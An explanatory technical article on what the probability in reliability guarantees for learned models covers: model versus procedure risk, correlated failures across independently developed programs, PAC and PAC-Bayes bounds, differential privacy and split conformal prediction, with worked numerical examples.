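# Probability over training runs and probability over inputs in guarantees for learned models

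## Two sources of chance: the training run and the input

A learned model, such as a junk-mail filter, image classifier or chatbot, is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. These models make mistakes, so the people who build, buy or regulate them want guarantees, usually something like "this system fails on at most 1% of inputs". The probability in such a guarantee can range over the inputs that one finished model will meet. It can also range over the models that training might have produced, since training involves chance and a second run would have given a different model. A failure rate averaged over both can be correct even if the one model that a hospital or bank has installed fails far more often.

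### From a training procedure to a checkpoint

To train a network, developers first take a finite *training sample* from a source of data, such as labelled photographs or text from the web. They also choose an architecture (the network's layout), an optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce its errors on the sample) and settings such as the size of each adjustment and when to stop. The data source and these choices make up the *training procedure*.

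The procedure alone does not determine the model, because the optimizer usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. A number called the *seed* sets these random choices. A *training run* is one execution of the procedure on one training sample with one seed. During the run, the software periodically saves the weights as a *checkpoint*, and the developer eventually deploys one of these checkpoints. To find out how good it is, the developer tests it on *held-out data*, meaning examples that nobody used to train or choose the model.

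*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a published family of language models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five model sizes. In the terms above, that is five procedures and fifty runs.

The seed controls several random draws. *Signal and Noise* (2025) separately measures the noise from the starting weights, the noise from the order of the documents, and the variation between neighbouring checkpoints of a single run. Fixing one of these does not remove the others. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark scores still vary a good deal when the data order stays the same and only the starting weights change. The training sample and the test data are also random draws. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, lists both among the things a fair comparison of learning methods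 has to allow for, along with randomness inside the learning algorithm and wrong labels in the test set.

Chatbots and other generative models add one more. A language model normally computes probabilities for the next word and then picks a word at random, so the same checkpoint can answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from the draw of the question with the law of total variance. Write $A(x,\varepsilon)$ for the model's score on question $x$ when $\varepsilon$ stands for the random numbers behind the answer:

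$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big(E_\varepsilon[A]\big) + E_x\big(\operatorname{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big)$$

The term $\operatorname{Var}_x(E_\varepsilon[A])$ measures how much the model's average score varies between questions, and $E_x(\operatorname{Var}_\varepsilon[A])$ measures how much its score varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. Suppose a rigid model always gets the same half of the questions right, and an erratic one gets every question right half the time. Both score 50% with a total variance of 0.25. This variance is all between questions for the rigid model and all within questions for the erratic one, so asking a question again often changes the erratic model's score but never the rigid model's.

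### Model risk and procedure risk

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, define two quantities that people often treat as one. Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs $X$ together with their correct answers $Y$, and let $\ell$ be a loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The *model risk* of a fixed model $f$ is

$$R_P(f) = E\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

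The expectation here is over inputs only. With the simple loss, $R_P(f)$ is the failure rate of $f$ on inputs from $P$, and the same model will generally have a different risk on a different distribution of inputs.

Now let $A$ be the training procedure (Luo and Barber say "algorithm") and $n$ the size of the training sample. A run on the sample $D_n$ with seed $\xi$ returns the model $\hat f = A(D_n;\xi)$. The *procedure risk* is the model risk averaged over the samples and seeds that might have come up:

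$$R_{P,n}(A) = E\big[R_P(\hat f)\big]$$

Before the training run, $R_P(\hat f)$ is a random quantity. The run fixes its value, so seeds the run did not use no longer affect it, though nobody knows the value exactly. For a generative model, both definitions also average over the random choice of output.

Which of the two a company needs depends on what it sells. Dietterich imagines a company that trains a blood cell classifier and sells it as part of an instrument. Every customer gets the same model, so the company cares about model risk. Dietterich's other company sells a mail program that learns each user's idea of junk and retrains itself periodically, so what it really sells is a procedure.

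It is easy to confuse a claim about one fitted model with a claim about the procedure that trained it. Luo and Barber give the example of a paper that states "Logistic regression performs well on this problem" after testing one fitted model on held-out data. The test is good evidence about that model but much weaker evidence about logistic regression. Estimating procedure risk by experiment generally takes far more data.

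### Models as rows, inputs as columns

The two sources of chance can be represented by a grid with a row for every model that the training procedure could return and a column for every possible input. A cell holds 1 if that model fails on that input and 0 if it succeeds. For a chatbot, the cell holds a probability of failure instead. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) similarly assigns a score to each pair of ordinary program and input. Chance enters once when somebody develops the program and again when somebody uses it.

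The average along a model's row, with each input weighted by how often it occurs, is that model's risk. The average down an input's column is the share of possible models that fail on that input. The average of the whole grid is the procedure risk, which is the same whether one averages over inputs or models first.

Procedures with the same overall average risk can fail in very different ways, as three imaginary procedures show, each with a procedure risk of exactly 1%. Under the "scattered" procedure, every model fails on its own random 1% of inputs. Under the "shared" procedure, all models fail on the same 1% of inputs. Under the "lottery" procedure, one model in 100 fails on every input and the rest never fail.

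| | Scattered | Shared | Lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procedure risk | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Risk of a single model (row average) | 1% for every model | 1% for every model | 0% for 99 models in 100, 100% for the other |
| Share of models that fail on an input (column average) | 1% for every input | 100% on the bad inputs, 0% elsewhere | 1% for every input |
| Chance that two separately trained models both fail on one random input | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
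| Chance that one random model fails on two random inputs | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |

If a model's failures are scattered across inputs, a clinic that runs 1,000 inputs through it should expect about 10 failures. The clinic could notice nearly all of them by running a second, separately trained model on the same inputs, because the second model succeeds on 99% of the inputs where the first fails.

With a shared model the clinic should again expect about 10 failures. Adding a second model or retraining no longer helps, because the new model fails on exactly the same inputs. But anyone who has found the bad inputs for one model has found them for all, and can send those cases to a person.

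With a lottery model, the clinic sees either no failures or 1,000, and neither outcome matches the 1% figure. But if the clinic knows it has a lottery model, it can find out which kind by testing a single input.

The promise "your model fails on at most 1% of inputs" is true of every scattered model and every shared model, but false of one lottery model in 100. The procedure risk is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. The number of trained models in use also matters. A developer that ships one lottery checkpoint to a million customers has a 1% chance of giving all of them a model that fails on every input. If it trained a new model for each customer, about 10,000 customers would get such a model and the rest would get a perfect one.

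### The difficulty function

Engineers worked out the theory of the column average in the 1980s for handwritten software. They were interested in N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification, every version runs on each input, and a majority vote decides the output. If the versions failed independently, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would both fail on only one in a million.

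Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum with a journal version later that year, showed what is wrong with this arithmetic. They imagine a population of programmers who could write to a given specification, and let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion whose programs fail on input $x$. In the grid, $\theta(x)$ is the column average, the chance that a randomly developed program fails on $x$. They call $\theta$ the "intensity of coincident errors", while Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call it the difficulty function.

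Suppose two teams work with no contact at all, so that their programs are two independent draws from the population. On a fixed input $x$, both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. For an input $X$ that arrives at random, the chance that both fail is the average of this over inputs:

$$E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}[\theta(X)]$$

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared average. The variance adds to this, and it is zero only if all the inputs that can occur are equally difficult. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, however carefully the managers kept the teams apart. One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which raises the odds that the other has failed too.

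Eckhardt and Lee also distinguish the failure probability of a particular program from the average over the population of programs. They compare this to hardware, where engineers want to know the reliability of a particular device but usually predict it from tests on other devices of the same type.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that the choice of program and the choice of input play dual roles in this model. The same algebra with the roles swapped shows that the chance that one random model fails on two random inputs is the squared procedure risk plus the variance of $R_P(\hat f)$ between models. This accounts for the last two lines of the table above, because the shared procedure has all its variance between columns and the lottery has all of it between rows.

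Littlewood and Miller also let the teams use different development methods, each with its own difficulty function. For methods $A$ and $B$, the chance of a joint failure becomes $E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and joint failures are less likely than they would be under independence. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

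They also give a grid of four possible programs and five inputs, small enough to check by hand. The percentage beside each input is how often it occurs. The last column shows each program's failure rate, which follows from the other columns.

| Program | Chance that a team writes it | x1 (99%) | x2 (0.1%) | x3 (0.4%) | x4 (0.45%) | x5 (0.05%) | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
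| π1 | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.55% |
| π2 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.85% |
| π3 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.85% |
| π4 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05% |
| Difficulty θ(x) | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58% on average |

A customer has a 60% chance of getting a program that fails on 0.85% of inputs and a 30% chance of getting one that fails on 0.05%. No program in the grid has a failure rate of 0.58%. Two independently written programs fail together on 0.37% of inputs, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

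Littlewood and colleagues thought that nobody was likely to measure $\theta(x)$ for a real project, because it would take a great many independently written programs. AI has since made such programs much easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, a standard exercise in this field since the 1980s. They kept the 48 versions that passed an entry test and ran them on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty versions made the same geometrical mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Failures were just as uneven across versions, as 27 never failed while one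 failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all the failures. However, each version came from a different combination of agent, model and programming language, so the experiment sampled a mixture of procedures rather than repeated runs of one.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using the same procedure and changing only the seed. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs, so its difficulty is about 0.64, although the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy over the whole test set. Test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.15 percentage points between runs, and most of that variation came from which images the test set happened to contain. The columns therefore differ far more than the rows, and in the terms used above, this procedure is much closer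 to "shared" than to "lottery", at least in average accuracy. Jordan found that the networks' true accuracies did differ substantially between runs when training was unstable or when test inputs came from a different distribution than the training data.

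## How to read what a guarantee's probability covers

Published bounds on learned models are hard to compare, partly because they sometimes concern different quantities, as *Generalization Error Bounds via mth Central Moments of the Information Density* (2020) points out.

A reader can usually tell what a guarantee's probability covers by listing what is random, what is fixed before the random draws, and how the probabilities nest. The random quantities can include the training sample, the seed, the test data, the input and, for a chatbot, the random numbers used to generate its answer. The guarantee is about a training procedure if the sample and seed are random, and about a checkpoint if they are fixed.

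Nesting matters because the same words can describe very different promises. Suppose a vendor says that "the probability of failure is at most 1%". Write $S$ for the training sample, $\xi$ for the seed and $X$ for the input. The vendor may have put everything into a single probability:

$$P_{S,\xi,X}\big(\hat f \text{ fails on } X\big) \le 0.01$$

This is a procedure risk of 1%. Or the vendor may have put a probability over inputs inside a probability over training runs:

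$$P_{S,\xi}\Big(P_X\big(\hat f \text{ fails on } X\big) \le 0.01\Big) \ge 0.95$$

Now at least 95% of runs return a model that fails on at most 1% of inputs. A vertical bar is another clue, because whatever follows it is held fixed. Luo and Barber write model risk as $E[\ell(\hat f(X),Y) \mid \hat f]$, and deleting "$\mid \hat f$" gives procedure risk.

The table applies this to four common guarantees.

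| Guarantee | Written out | Random | Fixed beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected-risk bound | $E_{S,\xi}[R(\hat f)] \le \varepsilon$ | Training sample, seed and input, all averaged together | The procedure |
| PAC bound | $P_S\big(R(\hat f_S) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta$ | Training sample on the outside, input on the inside | The procedure |
| Held-out test bound | $P_T\big(R(f) \le U(T)\big) \ge 1-\delta$ | Test set on the outside, input on the inside | The checkpoint |
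| Differential privacy | $P_\xi\big(A(D;\xi)\in O\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}P_\xi\big(A(D';\xi)\in O\big)+\delta$ | Only the procedure's own random choices | The procedure and both data sets |

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" refers to the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the share of inputs on which the model may fail. "Probably" refers to the confidence parameter $\delta$, the share of training samples for which the guarantee may be false. If training also uses a random seed, $\delta$ has to account for the seed too. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, points out that a bound on the average over training samples isn't strictly PAC, and recalls the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov suggesting "expectedly approximately correct" for it. The name never caught on, so readers often have to check the formula to see which kind of bound they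 have.

In a held-out test bound, only the upper limit $U(T)$ that the tester calculates from the test set $T$ varies. Conformal prediction, which attaches a set of plausible answers to each input, usually averages over its calibration data as well as the inputs. A formal proof that a given network never errs on a given set of inputs involves no probability at all.

### Converting between averages and single runs

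Someone who buys a single model wants to know how often a run goes badly. A procedure risk gives a weak answer through Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that cannot be negative:

$$P\big(R(\hat f) \ge t\big) \le \frac{E[R(\hat f)]}{t}$$

With a mean risk of 0.1% and $t = 1\%$, the right-hand side is 10%. So as many as one run in ten could return a model with a 1% failure rate, ten times the stated mean, but only if the models from the other nine never fail.

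Training runs are often much more alike than this, but even a learning algorithm with the best possible guarantee on average risk can come close to Markov's limit. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*. The algorithm in the title is a prediction rule with an optimal guarantee on average risk, and Manfred Warmuth had conjectured that its high-probability guarantee was also optimal. For every practically interesting class of classifiers, Aden-Ali and colleagues constructed a version of the rule that keeps the optimal average guarantee but has a high-probability bound no better than the one Markov's inequality gives.

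A PAC bound has the opposite weakness because it limits how often training runs go wrong but not how badly. With $\delta = 0.05$, about 50 of 1,000 runs may break the bound by any amount. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and those 50 models fail on every input while the rest just meet the bound, the average risk is 5.95%. The usual remedy is a smaller $\delta$, which tends to require little extra data because $\delta$ enters most PAC bounds only through a logarithm.

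### What delta means once the run is over

Training fixes the checkpoint's risk, which is either below the bound or not. A PAC bound or a test therefore does not imply that "there is a 95% chance that this model fails on at most 1% of inputs." $\delta$ describes the method of issuing guarantees. If $\delta = 0.05$, someone who uses the method many times, on fresh data each time, will issue a false guarantee at most 5% of the time in the long run. A 95% confidence interval has the same meaning.

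This matters in practice when developers publish only passing results. Suppose 1,000 developers each test a model against a 1% limit, using a test that passes 5% of bad models and 95% of good ones. If 900 of the models are bad, then 45 bad models and 95 good ones pass. About a third of the published certificates are false, even though every developer tested honestly with $\delta = 0.05$. To put a probability on one particular model, a buyer would also need to know how common bad models were before the test, which neither a PAC bound nor a test provides.

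### Choosing a run by its results

Developers often train several models and deploy the one with the best results. The deployed model is then not a random draw from the training procedure, so a guarantee about a random training run doesn't apply to it. The model may well be better than average, but the guarantee isn't evidence of that.

Alquier shows what goes wrong in the mathematics. Take one model $h$ that somebody fixed before seeing a sample of $n$ examples, and let $r(h)$ be its error rate on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives

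$$P_S\left(R(h) \le r(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

This is true of each model separately, but each has its own 5% of samples on which it looks much better than it is. Anyone who picks the model with the lowest $r(h)$ is likely to pick one for which the sample falls in that 5%.

For example, suppose 100 models do no better than independent coin tosses on a yes-or-no question, so that each has a true risk of 50%. On 1,000 examples, the margin in the formula is 3.9 percentage points. The lowest error rate among the 100 models will typically be about 46%. The bound for the model with that error rate will be below 50%, and therefore false, about half the time instead of 5% of the time.

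To cover the chosen model, the words "for all" have to move inside the probability. With $M$ candidates, one can allow each of them a failure chance of only $\delta/M$ and add these up:

$$P_S\left(\text{for all } h:\; R(h) \le r(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

Alquier attributes the $\ln M$ term to having to learn which of the $M$ predictors is best. The term adds little to the bound when $M$ is small. In Alquier's example, the best of 100 classifiers has an error rate of 26% on 1,000 examples, and the bound at $\delta = 0.05$ is 32.2%. If somebody had picked that classifier in advance, the bound would have been 29.9%. But $M$ has to count every candidate the developer might have chosen, including those from unreported runs.

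A company can also make selection part of the training procedure. If it always trains 100 seeds and deploys the one that does best on a validation set, that whole process has its own procedure risk. The company would have to establish that risk separately, because the figure for a single seed doesn't account for selection.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy uses the same Greek letters for a different kind of guarantee. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 to limit what a published result can reveal about any one person. A procedure $A$ is differentially private if the inequality in the table holds for every pair of data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and for every set $O$ of possible outputs. The probability is only over the procedure's random choices, with no distribution over inputs. $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can change the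 probability of any outcome, so it isn't a failure rate.

For example, in an old survey method, a pollster asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheat answers "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the survey is differentially private with $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$ and $\delta = 0$.

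Suppose another pollster just asks for the truth. Both files may contain the same "yes", and nobody can tell from that answer which survey protected the respondent. Similarly, one developer may add carefully measured noise during training while another adds none, and both could in principle produce checkpoints with the same weights. To check a privacy claim, a buyer therefore has to examine the training procedure, including the code, the amount of noise and the evidence that the developer ran it as described. Extracting a person's medical record from the checkpoint would count against the claim, but failing to extract anything doesn't establish it.

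### PAC-Bayes bounds

Training a neural network means choosing among all possible settings of its weights, so the $\ln M$ term becomes very large. Alquier gives the example of a small network with 100 hidden units that reads 100 by 100 pixel images, where every weight is either $-1$ or $+1$. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}100}$ such networks. With 10,000 training images, the margin in the formula above is about 5.9, or 590%. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous* because no failure rate can exceed 100% anyway.

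PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the late 1990s, replace the count of models with a comparison between two probability distributions. Before seeing the sample, somebody fixes a *prior* $Q_0$, a distribution over models. After seeing it, they choose another distribution $Q$, called the *posterior*, which favours models that fit the data. For a network, $Q$ might be the trained weights plus random noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from the prior:

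$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert Q_0) = E_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{Q_0(h)}\right]$$

A standard version of the bound, which Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, trace to David McAllester, holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, for all $Q$ at once:

$$E_{h\sim Q}[R(h)] \le E_{h\sim Q}[r(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert Q_0)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

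With $n = 60{,}000$ examples, a divergence of 5,000 and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is $\ln(9{,}798) \approx 9.2$, so the gap is $\sqrt{5{,}009.2/120{,}000} \approx 0.204$. If models drawn from $Q$ make no mistakes on the training data, the bound on their average risk is about 20%. Nearly all of this comes from the divergence. Lowering $\delta$ from one in twenty to one in a million raises the gap only from 0.2043 to 0.2045. Halving the gap would take about four times as much data or a quarter of the divergence.

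The choice of prior therefore matters a lot. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one model, the divergence is $\ln(1/Q_0(h))$, which equals $\ln M$ when the prior treats $M$ models as equally likely. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies PAC-Bayes bounds to the choice of a prompt, the instruction text given to a language model, and notes that an uninformative prior can make the bounds vacuous when examples are few. Suppose somebody uses 100 examples to choose a 20-word prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. A uniform prior gives a divergence of 216 and a gap of 1.05, which is useless, while a prior that favours natural-sounding prompts might reduce the divergence to 40 and the gap to 0.48.

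The proof is short, and it shows where each probability enters. For any one model fixed in advance, the average of $e^{2n(R(h)-r(h))^2}$ over samples is at most $2\sqrt n$. The prior doesn't depend on the sample, so the limit still holds after averaging over models drawn from $Q_0$:

$$E_S\,E_{h\sim Q_0}\left[e^{2n(R(h)-r(h))^2}\right] \le 2\sqrt n$$

By Markov's inequality, the inner average exceeds $2\sqrt n/\delta$ for at most a fraction $\delta$ of samples. For all other samples, a general inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan allows a switch from $Q_0$ to any $Q$ at the cost of the divergence:

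$$E_{h\sim Q}\left[2n(R(h)-r(h))^2\right] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert Q_0)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}$$

The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so dividing by $2n$ and taking the square root gives the bound. The developer may look at the data while choosing $Q$, because the switch works for every $Q$ on the same sample. Choosing the prior after looking at that sample would invalidate the proof.

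These bounds became popular after Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained useful bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9, then adjusted the weights and the amount of noise around them to make the bound as small as possible. Their smallest bound on the error rate was 16.1%, for a network with 471,000 parameters and a divergence of 5,144. With the noise, that network had an error rate of 2.8% on the training images and 3.4% on test images.

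The square-root formula would have given about 24%. Dziugaite and Roy used a tighter version, which replaces $2(R-r)^2$ with $r\ln\frac{r}{R}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-R}$ and helps most when the training error is small. As a check, they trained a network on random labels, which it could memorise but not learn from. The divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound correctly became vacuous.

The 16.1% is an average over $Q$, so it applies to a classifier that draws new weights from $Q$ every time it classifies an image. Few people would deploy such a classifier. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient should get the same answer if the doctor runs the program twice.

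The bound also doesn't cover the ordinary network at the centre of the noise, and Dziugaite and Roy leave control of its error to future work. By Markov's inequality, an average error of 16.1% is compatible with up to 32% of the networks in $Q$ being no better than a coin toss. The measured error of 3.4% makes this very unlikely in their experiment, but that evidence comes from the test images, not the bound.

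### From a random model to one drawn model

One way to get a deterministic classifier is to let all the models in $Q$ vote. The vote is wrong on an input only if models with at least half the weight are wrong on it. Markov's inequality limits the share of inputs where this can happen, so the risk of the vote is at most twice the average risk of the models. Dziugaite and Roy's 16.1% bound would become 32.2% for the vote, although in practice votes usually do better than the average model. Voting also takes a lot of computation for a large network, because it means running thousands of copies on every input.

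A *disintegrated* bound covers one model that the developer draws from $Q$ and keeps. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) calls these bounds "single-draw" and notes that they hold for the observed training set and the returned model. According to *On information captured by neural networks* (2023), they are the hardest kind to obtain, and bounds on the average are the easiest.

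Viallard and colleagues credit the idea to Catoni and to Blanchard and Fleuret, both in 2007, and a general version to Rivasplata and colleagues in 2020. The proof starts from the same inequality as before. But instead of averaging over all of $Q$, it weights each model $h$ by the ratio $Q_0(h)/Q_S(h)$, where $Q_S$ is the posterior that the procedure computes from the sample. Markov's inequality then applies to the sample and the drawn model together. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over both,

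$$R(h) \le r(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{Q_S(h)}{Q_0(h)}+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Neither side now averages over $Q$, and the log ratio for the drawn model replaces the divergence. This ratio often varies little between draws. If the prior and posterior are normal distributions with the same spread and a divergence of 5,000, the log ratio has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 100. In the earlier example with 60,000 examples, the gap would then nearly always lie between 0.20 and 0.21, so a certificate for one fixed network is almost as tight here as one for the average over $Q$.

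Viallard and colleagues found that the changing ratio makes the bound hard to minimise during training. They proposed a version that uses the Rényi divergence instead, a measure of distance between the whole distributions that doesn't depend on the draw. They estimate that their extra $\delta$ terms add only about 0.002 with 5,000 examples. But with the normal distributions above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 10,000 instead of 5,000, which raises the gap from 0.20 to 0.29. The more stable version is worth using when it leads training to a posterior closer to the prior.

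A disintegrated bound also allows less choice than the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, which holds for all $Q$ at once, so a developer can try several and keep the best. The disintegrated bound holds only for one random draw from the posterior produced by a procedure chosen in advance. Someone who draws 20 models and deploys the one with the best score must therefore correct for that selection, for example by using $\delta/20$ for each model, just as if they had trained with 20 different seeds.

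Bastian and colleagues turn this into a procedure that learns a posterior, draws one model from it, and computes the bound for that model. They apply it to weighted votes, where the random draw picks the voters' weights and the resulting vote is deterministic. One of their theorems shows why it's worth checking which quantity is inside the probability even in a disintegrated bound. To let the voters learn from data, they split the sample in two and build one vote from each half, and the theorem covers a weighted average of the two votes' risks. With equal weights, a bound of 5% allows one vote to fail on 10% of inputs if the other never fails, so a customer who receives only one of the two should read the bound as 10%.

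### Bounds for language models

A single network with continuous weights has an infinite divergence from a smooth prior, because the prior assigns zero probability to any exact setting of the weights. Dziugaite and Roy avoided this by adding noise to the weights. Most of the work on language models instead compresses the weights, which leaves a limited number of possible models, each with a description of known length. The prior can then assign higher probability to models with shorter descriptions, and a model with a $C$-bit description has a divergence of roughly $C\ln 2$.

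In Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, this works for a model with four billion parameters. The training method in their title rewards a language model whenever an automatic checker accepts its answer. Earlier bounds for language models didn't handle the random choice of words in an answer. Zhu and colleagues rewrite each answer as a fixed function of the prompt, the weights and a list of random numbers drawn in advance. The random numbers then behave like part of the input. For $m$ training prompts and $k$ sampled answers to each, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all models $h$ at once:

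$$\text{accuracy}(h) \ge \text{training accuracy}(h) - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2+2\ln C(h)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The probability here is over the prompts and the random numbers, while the base model and the scheme for encoding updates to it are fixed. Because "for all" is inside the probability, the bound holds for all the models at once, so the researchers could choose a model by its training results. They tried three learning rates and kept the one that gave the highest training reward, which would have invalidated a bound for a single model fixed in advance.

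The difficulty is making $C(h)$ small enough. They first trained a "teacher" model in the usual way, then trained a "student" to imitate it while changing only a small set of numbers, and finally rounded those numbers to five levels. They tested this on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million examples in each area. In all four, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. In the three smaller areas, the penalty for generalising to new prompts was 7–8%, which, by the formula, means the student's update fits in about a kilobyte.

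The guarantee covers the compressed student, which kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, but not the teacher, which most developers would rather deploy. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same objection to earlier work, including a bound for a version of the language model LLaMA2 that stores each weight in two bits. Such a bound may not hold for the original model.

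A non-vacuous bound can also be weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits on the loss of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, where guessing uniformly from its vocabulary would score 15.62 bits. The bound is equivalent to guessing among about 29,000 word pieces instead of about 50,000. The model's measured loss was 7.37 bits, equivalent to guessing among about 165. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the bound rose to 20.11 bits and became vacuous.

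If the goal is only to certify a finished model, fresh data usually gives a tighter guarantee than any of these bounds. Zhu and colleagues show that the compression penalty disappears when the evaluation data played no part in choosing the model, even if that data comes from a different distribution than the training prompts. With 4,096 fresh prompts and $\delta = 0.05$, the remaining margin is about 2 percentage points, and it applies to the uncompressed teacher as well as the student. Dziugaite and Roy likewise got an upper bound of about 3% from held-out images, against 16–22% from PAC-Bayes, though their aim was to explain why trained networks work on new data at all. For certification, bounds computed from training data are mainly useful when there are too few labelled examples to set any aside.

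## Conformal prediction: coverage on average and coverage for one calibrated model

Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers for each input without changing the model. Its guarantee concerns *coverage*, the share of inputs whose set contains the correct answer. Like procedure risk, the guaranteed coverage is usually an average. But for the most common version of the method, statisticians also know exactly how far one calibrated model's coverage can fall below that average.

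### Split conformal prediction

The common version is *split* conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe it in four steps:

1. Train a model $\hat f$ on one part of the labelled data and keep $n$ other examples for calibration.
2. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is larger the worse the answer $y$ fits the model's prediction for $x$, such as the error $|y-\hat f(x)|$. Compute it for every calibration example, using the correct answer.
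3. Let $\alpha$ be the share of inputs on which the set may miss the correct answer, and $l$ the integer part of $(n+1)\alpha$. Sort the scores and take the $(n+1-l)$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$.
4. For a new input $x$, output every answer $y$ with $s(x,y)\le\hat q$.

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days patients will stay. The hospital calibrates on 100 patients with $\alpha = 10\%$, so $l = 10$ and the threshold is the 91st smallest error. If that error is 2.5 days, the hospital reports each later prediction plus or minus 2.5 days. For a classifier, the score could be one minus the probability that the model gives to a label, and the set would contain every label above some probability.

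The method guarantees that

$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $C(X_{n+1})$ is the set for a new input. The proof is a matter of counting. The new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in a ranking with the 100 calibration scores. The range misses the true length of stay only if the new score takes one of the top 10 places, which has a probability of 10/101, or 9.9%. This works for any model, although a bad model will have large errors and therefore wide ranges.

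The probability is over the calibration data and the new input together, while the model stays fixed. The guarantee therefore applies to a particular checkpoint, and Hulsman (2022) notes in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* that the training data doesn't have to come from the same distribution as the calibration data and new inputs. But the guarantee is still marginal, because it averages over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. The hospital draws only one, and if those 100 patients happened to be unusually predictable, the threshold is too low for later patients.

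### How much coverage varies between calibration sets

Write $D$ for the calibration set and $c(D)$ for the coverage that the calibrated model achieves on future inputs. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and no two scores are equal, then

$$c(D)\sim\mathrm{Beta}(n+1-l,\;l)$$

This follows from replacing each calibration score with the share of future inputs that will score lower. Whatever the model and the data, these shares behave like $n$ independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the $(n+1-l)$-th smallest share, which follows the Beta distribution. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Samuel Wilks found the same distribution in 1941 for ranges meant to contain a given share of a population.

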